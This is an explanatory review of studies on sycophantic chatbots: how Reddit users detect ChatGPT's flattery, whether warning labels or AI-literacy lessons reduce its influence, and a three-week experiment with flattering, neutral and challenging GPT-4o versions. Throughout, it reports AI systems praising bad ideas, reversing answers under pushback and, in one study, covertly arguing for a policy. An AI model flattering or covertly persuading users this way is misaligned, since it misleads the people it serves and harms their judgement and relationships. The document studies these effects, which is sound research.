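Some users notice flattery from everyday assistants too. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all written between July and December 2025. Users described several ways of detecting flattery:

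- Stock phrases: they noticed that replies began with words such as "Perfect" or "Beautiful" whatever the question.
- Weak ideas: one person with a startup proposed business ideas that they knew were poor, and ChatGPT supported them all.
- Other sources: people gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, compared versions of ChatGPT, or checked a book or search engine.
- Inconsistent answers: they rephrased a question or objected to a reply, and ChatGPT reversed its position.
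- Posing as someone else: one user wrote as an irrational, hostile person, and ChatGPT accepted this person's account without criticism.

Most of these tests give users a comparison that a single conversation lacks. Suppose an impartial assistant would praise 20% of bad business plans and a sycophantic one would praise 90%. A user thinks her assistant is equally likely to be either kind, so she tests it with a plan she knows is bad. If the assistant praises the plan, she should become 82% sure that it is sycophantic. If it also praises a second bad plan, she should become 95% sure.

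Now suppose she submits a good plan, which the impartial assistant would praise 90% of the time and the sycophantic one 95%. Praise should raise her suspicion only from 50% to 51%. People normally ask about plans they think are good, so they can receive a lot of praise without learning much about their assistant.

Many users who noticed the flattery thought that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to keep them engaged, and one compared this to how social media platforms hold people's attention. They may be wrong about OpenAI's intention, but unlike the consumers in the studies of service robots, they were suspicious of a machine's flattery because they had thought about the company behind it.

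Recognising the flattery did not always protect users. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything, but said its answers still kept them in a cycle of worry. Another had learned to skip the compliments and read only the content. But the content may also be one-sided, and in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, it was one-sided facts that hardened people's opinions.

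Some users recognised the flattery only after they had come to rely on it. One had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it. When people began to say that the flattery was built in, the user lost that confidence, gave up the project and felt unable to tell what was real. Discounting the praise did not restore the user's original judgement, and someone who has relied on flattery for months may have no independent opinion to return to.

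Other users welcomed the validation. Some were dealing with trauma or isolation, and said affirming replies helped them through a crisis. One compared the replies to "unconditional positive regard", the acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought a therapist should offer. These users knew ChatGPT was affirming them but didn't think the affirmation was excessive, or didn't mind if it was. A researcher who asked only whether they trusted ChatGPT could easily mistake them for people who hadn't noticed the affirmation.

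Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 9.96% positive ones. Both figures are unreliable because they come from counting words. The 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "conversation", which appear in many posts unrelated to flattery. Counting emotional words may also misclassify a complaint about too much praise as positive.

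The people who wrote these posts also selected themselves. Someone who has never noticed flattery has little reason to discuss it on a forum, and Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more interested in technology than the general public. The posts are therefore useful for learning how people notice a chatbot's flattery, but not for estimating how many people notice it.

### What makes recognition more likely

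The experiments in which people noticed or disliked sycophancy differ in several ways from those in which they did not:

| Experiment | Form of sycophancy | What it concerned | Available comparison | Opinion of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, complimentary | Praise and agreement | The user's opinion | Its balanced opening | Less authentic than one that kept giving both sides |
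| Driverless cars, neutral | Agreement only | The user's opinion | Its balanced opening | More authentic than one that kept giving both sides |
| Factual questions | Gushing agreement | The user's own guess | Remembered use of ordinary chatbots | People followed it less than standard ChatGPT |
| Five levels of approval | Strong praise and approval | An invented conflict | Other replies in the series | Less trusted than moderate support |
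| Live chat about a quarrel | Approval of the user's conduct | The user's own quarrel | None | More trusted than a critic |
| Faulty programs | Agreement with mistakes | The user's own diagnosis | A second chatbot | No significant difference in reliability |

The evidence is strongest for the manner of the flattery, because Sun and Wang varied the compliments while keeping the subject and the underlying model the same. People are more likely to object to effusive praise than to quiet endorsement. Developers who try to reduce sycophancy by removing the compliments may therefore just make the assistant more convincing if it still takes the user's side.

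It is less clear that people recognise flattery better when it concerns a stranger. Participants in the experiments on driverless cars and factual questions gave their own opinions and guesses, so the flattery was aimed at them, but many still noticed it. In the written dilemmas that Cheng and colleagues used, people had no real quarrel at stake and only imagined that a stranger's conduct was their own, yet they trusted the flattering AI more than the critical one.

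The user's stake in the answer may matter more. It is easy to accept that you have misremembered when Napoleon died, but a man who has been cruel to his brother has more reason to believe a chatbot that says he was only being honest. The kind of question also matters. Someone who asks for a date expects a correct answer, so a chatbot that repeats his wrong guess has obviously failed. When he asks whether he treated his brother fairly, "yes" is a normal reply. None of these experiments varied the stakes alone, so their effect remains untested.

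Comparing chatbots helps people notice flattery only if they know what to look for. Most of Bo and colleagues' students did not mention sycophancy even after using both chatbots. Carro's participants had an easier task, because their chatbot behaved very differently from the ones they knew. But people who compare a chatbot with ordinary assistants can notice only flattery that exceeds what those assistants usually give.

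These results suggest that people are least likely to notice flattery when their usual assistant calmly approves of something they have done and they do not seek a second opinion. The live chat came closest to this situation, although its participants were using an unfamiliar system.

### The same reply for a user and an onlooker

Vonk's comparison of targets and observers could be repeated with AI. One person would talk to a chatbot about a quarrel, another would read the conversation, and both would judge how flattering and trustworthy the chatbot was. A limited search found no such experiment. Rehani and colleagues studied only onlookers and leave the comparison between first-person and third-person judgements to future work.

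Onlookers who read the conversations were good at telling sycophantic chatbots from ones that challenged the user. They rated the sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic by 2.32 standard deviations in the second sample and 1.57 in the third. If ratings follow a bell curve, a reader of a sycophantic conversation would give a higher sycophancy rating than a reader of a challenging one about 95 times in 100 in the second sample and 87 in the third. However, the onlookers knew from the questionnaire what to look for, and the researchers had chosen conversations with a strong contrast.

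These onlookers' trust was barely correlated with overall sycophancy (−0.08 and −0.11). Users in the live chat trusted the sycophantic AI more than the critical one, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This difference would be expected if users, like Vonk's targets, judge their flatterers more kindly than onlookers do. But the two groups saw different conversations and answered different questions, which may explain the difference regardless of who received the flattery.

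A direct test would need a balanced chatbot as well as a sycophantic one. Otherwise, onlookers who distrust all chatbots would appear to have seen through the flattery. If users rated only the sycophantic chatbot more favourably than onlookers did, that would be better evidence that its approval had affected their judgement. Researchers could also ask some onlookers to imagine that the quarrel was their own, which would help separate the effect of taking the user's perspective from that of having something to lose.

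Onlookers might not always be the better judges of flattery. Vonk's observers knew more about the flatterer than his boss might, but a chatbot's user often knows more about the situation than an onlooker does. A woman who tells a chatbot about an argument with her sister may leave out that she shouted first. An onlooker who reads only her account could think the chatbot's approval quite reasonable, while she knows it doesn't take her shouting into account.

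## Whether warnings or longer use protect users

Some people in these experiments noticed flattery unaided, but many did not. An obvious remedy is to warn everybody. Legislators have begun to consider warning labels for AI, especially to protect minors, on the assumption that people can resist an influence they know about. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They reused the live chat about participants' own quarrels from the *Science* experiments, which several of them had worked on.

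### Four versions of a banner

This time, every participant got the flattering chatbot. Only the banner above the chat differed, and it stayed on screen throughout:

- no banner;
- an AI disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- a sycophancy warning, which identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- an impact warning, which repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

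The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings lowered several ratings of the chatbot. The table shows the differences from the group without a banner, as Cohen's d:

| Rating | Sycophancy warning | Impact warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in capability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
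| Quality of the replies | No significant change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No significant change | No significant change |

All the effects in the table are statistically significant but small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw a warning would trust the chatbot's integrity less than a random person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, and would think it less objective about 53% of the time. The evidence for the impact warning may be a little weaker than it looks. With groups of about 650 people, a d of 0.14 would normally give a p-value of about 0.01, but Ibrahim and colleagues report 0.002, and their other p-values for this warning's effects on ratings of the chatbot are similarly low.

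The lower trust is a mild form of discounting. The lower objectivity ratings suggest that the warnings also helped a few people recognise the flattery, though some participants may just have repeated what they had read in the banner. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report how many people read or believed the banner.

### Is there a gap between perception and influence?

A useful warning would make people feel less in the right and more willing to make amends. The next table gives the effects on both, again as Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals:

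| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact warning | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people perceive a sycophantic AI but not how much it influences them, and that warnings may therefore give users "a false sense of protection".

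The data support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. Before running the experiment, the researchers chose a d of 0.15 as the smallest benefit worth caring about. They would count a warning as ineffective only if its confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large. The impact warning meets this standard for willingness to make amends, where the interval allows a benefit of at most 0.09. The other three results for the two warnings are inconclusive by this standard, because their intervals allow benefits of up to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20.

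Finding that one effect is significant and another is not also doesn't establish a gap between them. The impact warning lowered ratings of objectivity by 0.11 and of feeling in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is significant, but the two are almost the same size. Researchers would have to test the difference between the effects to establish a gap, and Ibrahim and colleagues report no such test.

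The sycophancy warning lowered people's trust in the AI's integrity by 0.10 more than it lowered their sense of being in the right. If the two ratings correlated at about 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from −0.03 to 0.23, so the difference could be due to chance. The best evidence for such a gap is that the impact warning lowered trust in integrity by 0.16 without making people any more willing to make amends. That difference would probably be statistically significant, but it is the most favourable of several possible comparisons.

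The gap looks wider when the reductions are compared with the flattery's original effect. In the original live chat, participants trusted the flattering chatbot about 0.3 standard deviations more than the critical one, and felt more right by about 0.6. Relative to those differences, the two warnings removed more than half of the extra trust in the chatbot's integrity but only about a seventh of the extra feeling of being right. Even the largest reduction within the intervals, 0.20, would remove only a third of that feeling.

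But the original differences include the effect of criticism. The warning experiment had no unflattering chatbot, and participants did not rate their own conduct before the conversation, so it could not measure how much flattery alone affected them. If flattery had little effect, a warning could not have reduced that effect by much.

### Why a warned user might still be swayed

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot while the flattery works through their feelings, such as feeling understood and cared for. This explanation resembles the dual-attitudes account of the clothing-store experiments. The warnings did not significantly reduce those feelings, which fits the explanation but does not show that the feelings caused the influence. A user may also accept that a chatbot is too agreeable and still find its reasons convincing, as the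 political experiments suggest.

People may also accept that the warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The banner's wording may have made this easier. It told participants that the chatbot might validate them "even when you are wrong". A man who believes he was right to leave his sister out of a party can agree with that warning but think it would apply to him only if he had behaved badly.

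Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may make users rely on the system more by giving them a false sense that they understand it. They cite Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) as part of the evidence, but the results of that experiment suggest the opposite.

Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 final-year school students in Estonia to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. The other was a general introduction that took less than a minute. The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and decided whether to use that answer. Four of the answers were wrong.

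| Text | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lesson | 49% | 63% |
| General introduction | 56% | 81% |

Students who had read the longer lesson said they knew more about how ChatGPT worked but accepted its answers less often, though only the difference for right answers was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more sceptical of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

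The experiment was too small to show that such lessons are useless. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 27 percentage points in the share of wrong answers students accepted to a rise of 13. Students who read the lesson did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the other students, so it may have failed to teach those limitations, the part that mattered most. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that another AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

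Neither result provides much evidence about flattery, because ChatGPT's wrong answers to the puzzles were ordinary mistakes and the students had no personal reason to want the answers to be true.

### Warnings in political conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues cite one other test of warnings about sycophancy, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026). They say it showed that warning labels did not make sycophantic AI less able to make people overconfident in political discussions. This agrees with Ibrahim and colleagues' own result on a different subject, but they give no effect sizes for Marvel and Ju's test, so it may be just as inconclusive.

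Warnings have worked better against chatbots that set out to change people's minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that had instructions to argue for it and to hide this aim. Participants saw one of three displays:

| What participants saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
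| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying AI-generated content | 13.1 points |
| The same label, with the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain AI label did not help, probably because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to one, and 29.5% of those shown no label remembered seeing a label. This prior knowledge may also explain why the AI disclosure had no detectable effect in the conversations about quarrels. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. On this evidence, the requirement will do little by itself to protect users from persuasion or flattery.

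The fuller disclosure was much more specific than the sycophancy warning, but a general warning can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot then argued with each participant about a political question, usually against their view. The warnings reduced the change in participants' opinions by 48% (95% CI, 37% to 60%).

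Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. This is almost the reverse of the quarrel experiment, where warnings lowered trust but did not detectably lower influence. But Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI overall, not in the chatbot participants had just used, and people can decide that one chatbot is trying to manipulate them without thinking less of the others.

The difference in influence may also be smaller than it appears. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the change in opinions by an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. If answers varied as much as in the original live chat, the two warnings about sycophancy lowered how much people felt they were in the right by about 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 7, also about 2% of the range. Orchinik and Rand could measure such a small change more precisely because they asked people's opinions both before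 and after the conversation.

There are still reasons to expect warnings to work better against a chatbot that argues with users than against one that flatters them. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot about housing policy already has objections to its arguments, and a warning encourages them to use those objections. If they resist, they keep their original opinion. A woman whose chatbot approves of how she treated her brother has to think of the objections herself, and if she succeeds, she will think worse of her own behaviour. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results don't support this idea, since they found no evidence that the fuller disclosure worked differently for people who already favoured the policy.

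The content of the warning may also matter. People who saw the sycophancy banner read that the chatbot "may" agree with them, when it had been instructed to take their side. Awareness did protect Chandra and colleagues' simulated user, but she knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chose its replies. Researchers could give real users similar knowledge by showing them the flattering chatbot's instructions before they discuss a quarrel. More specific warnings do not always help, though. Orchinik and Rand told some participants which side their chatbot would argue for, and this made no significant difference beyond the general warning.

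### Three weeks with the same kind of chatbot

People might also learn to see through a chatbot without any warning, by using it for longer. After a dozen conversations in which it has never disagreed, its approval ought to mean less. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use in a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans, recruited to match the national population by age, gender and ethnicity.

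Some participants had 12 conversations each, four a week, with one of three versions of GPT-4o:

- a sycophantic version, which supported the user's views;
- a neutral version, whose replies went through a second step that removed any remaining validation;
- a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning.

A fourth group did not use a chatbot and only answered questions at the beginning and end. Participants with a chatbot chose from 16 topics, most of which involved possibly unwise behavior, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

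Participants with the sycophantic version did not seem to tire of it. They felt more understood than participants with the neutral version, and this difference grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. At the end, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched how the three versions were meant to behave. Those with the sycophantic version had therefore noticed that it was supportive, but the ratings do not show whether they thought it was excessively so.

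People generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends or family rather than the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks of use. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the difference, while greater certainty did not help explain it. The researchers did not vary how understood people felt independently of the chatbot's behaviour, so this analysis is weaker evidence about causes than the comparison between versions.

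The neutral version also provides a comparison that the *Science* experiments lacked. The sycophantic version did not leave people significantly more certain of their views, or more inclined to rate themselves above the average person, than the neutral one did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. These measures did not include how right people thought they had been, but the results suggest that a good part of the effect in the *Science* experiments may have come from the critical chatbot.

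### Less satisfaction with other people

The sycophantic version made participants less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version (d = 0.20). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged human company. Participants felt less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, by 0.56 points with the neutral version but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one.

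The paper's title implies that sycophantic AI made human contact less satisfying. But the neutral version could have made it more satisfying, for example by encouraging people to consider the other side of a disagreement. Comparing both groups with the group without a chatbot could have settled this, but that group did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured social satisfaction.

In a shorter experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then imagined talking about it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). This could make the flattery harder to detect, because a friend who knows both people in a quarrel may be able to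 tell the user that the chatbot's responses were too favorable.

### Which chatbot people chose

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people still prefer validation when a neutral chatbot is available. They gave 500 people short conversations with all three of their chatbot versions, unlabeled and in random order, and asked which they would most like to continue. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance.

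People who chose the flattering version were more likely than those who chose the other versions to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. Some users may therefore choose a flattering chatbot without believing that it is impartial, because they want company or comfort more than a judgement. Warning these users that the chatbot is biased would not address their reason for choosing it.

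These results show no sign that people learn to discount sycophancy within three weeks, but the experiment did not make learning easy. Each participant used only one version, so they could compare it only with whatever assistant they normally used. Participants were also paid, with a bonus for finishing all 12 conversations, which gave those who had grown suspicious a reason to continue.

Neither team tested a warning over repeated conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, and readers of the clothing store's leaflet seem to have lost their wariness within three days. A banner that slightly lowers trust on the first day could have less effect by the end of the month, or it could help a user recognise a pattern that one conversation would not have revealed.
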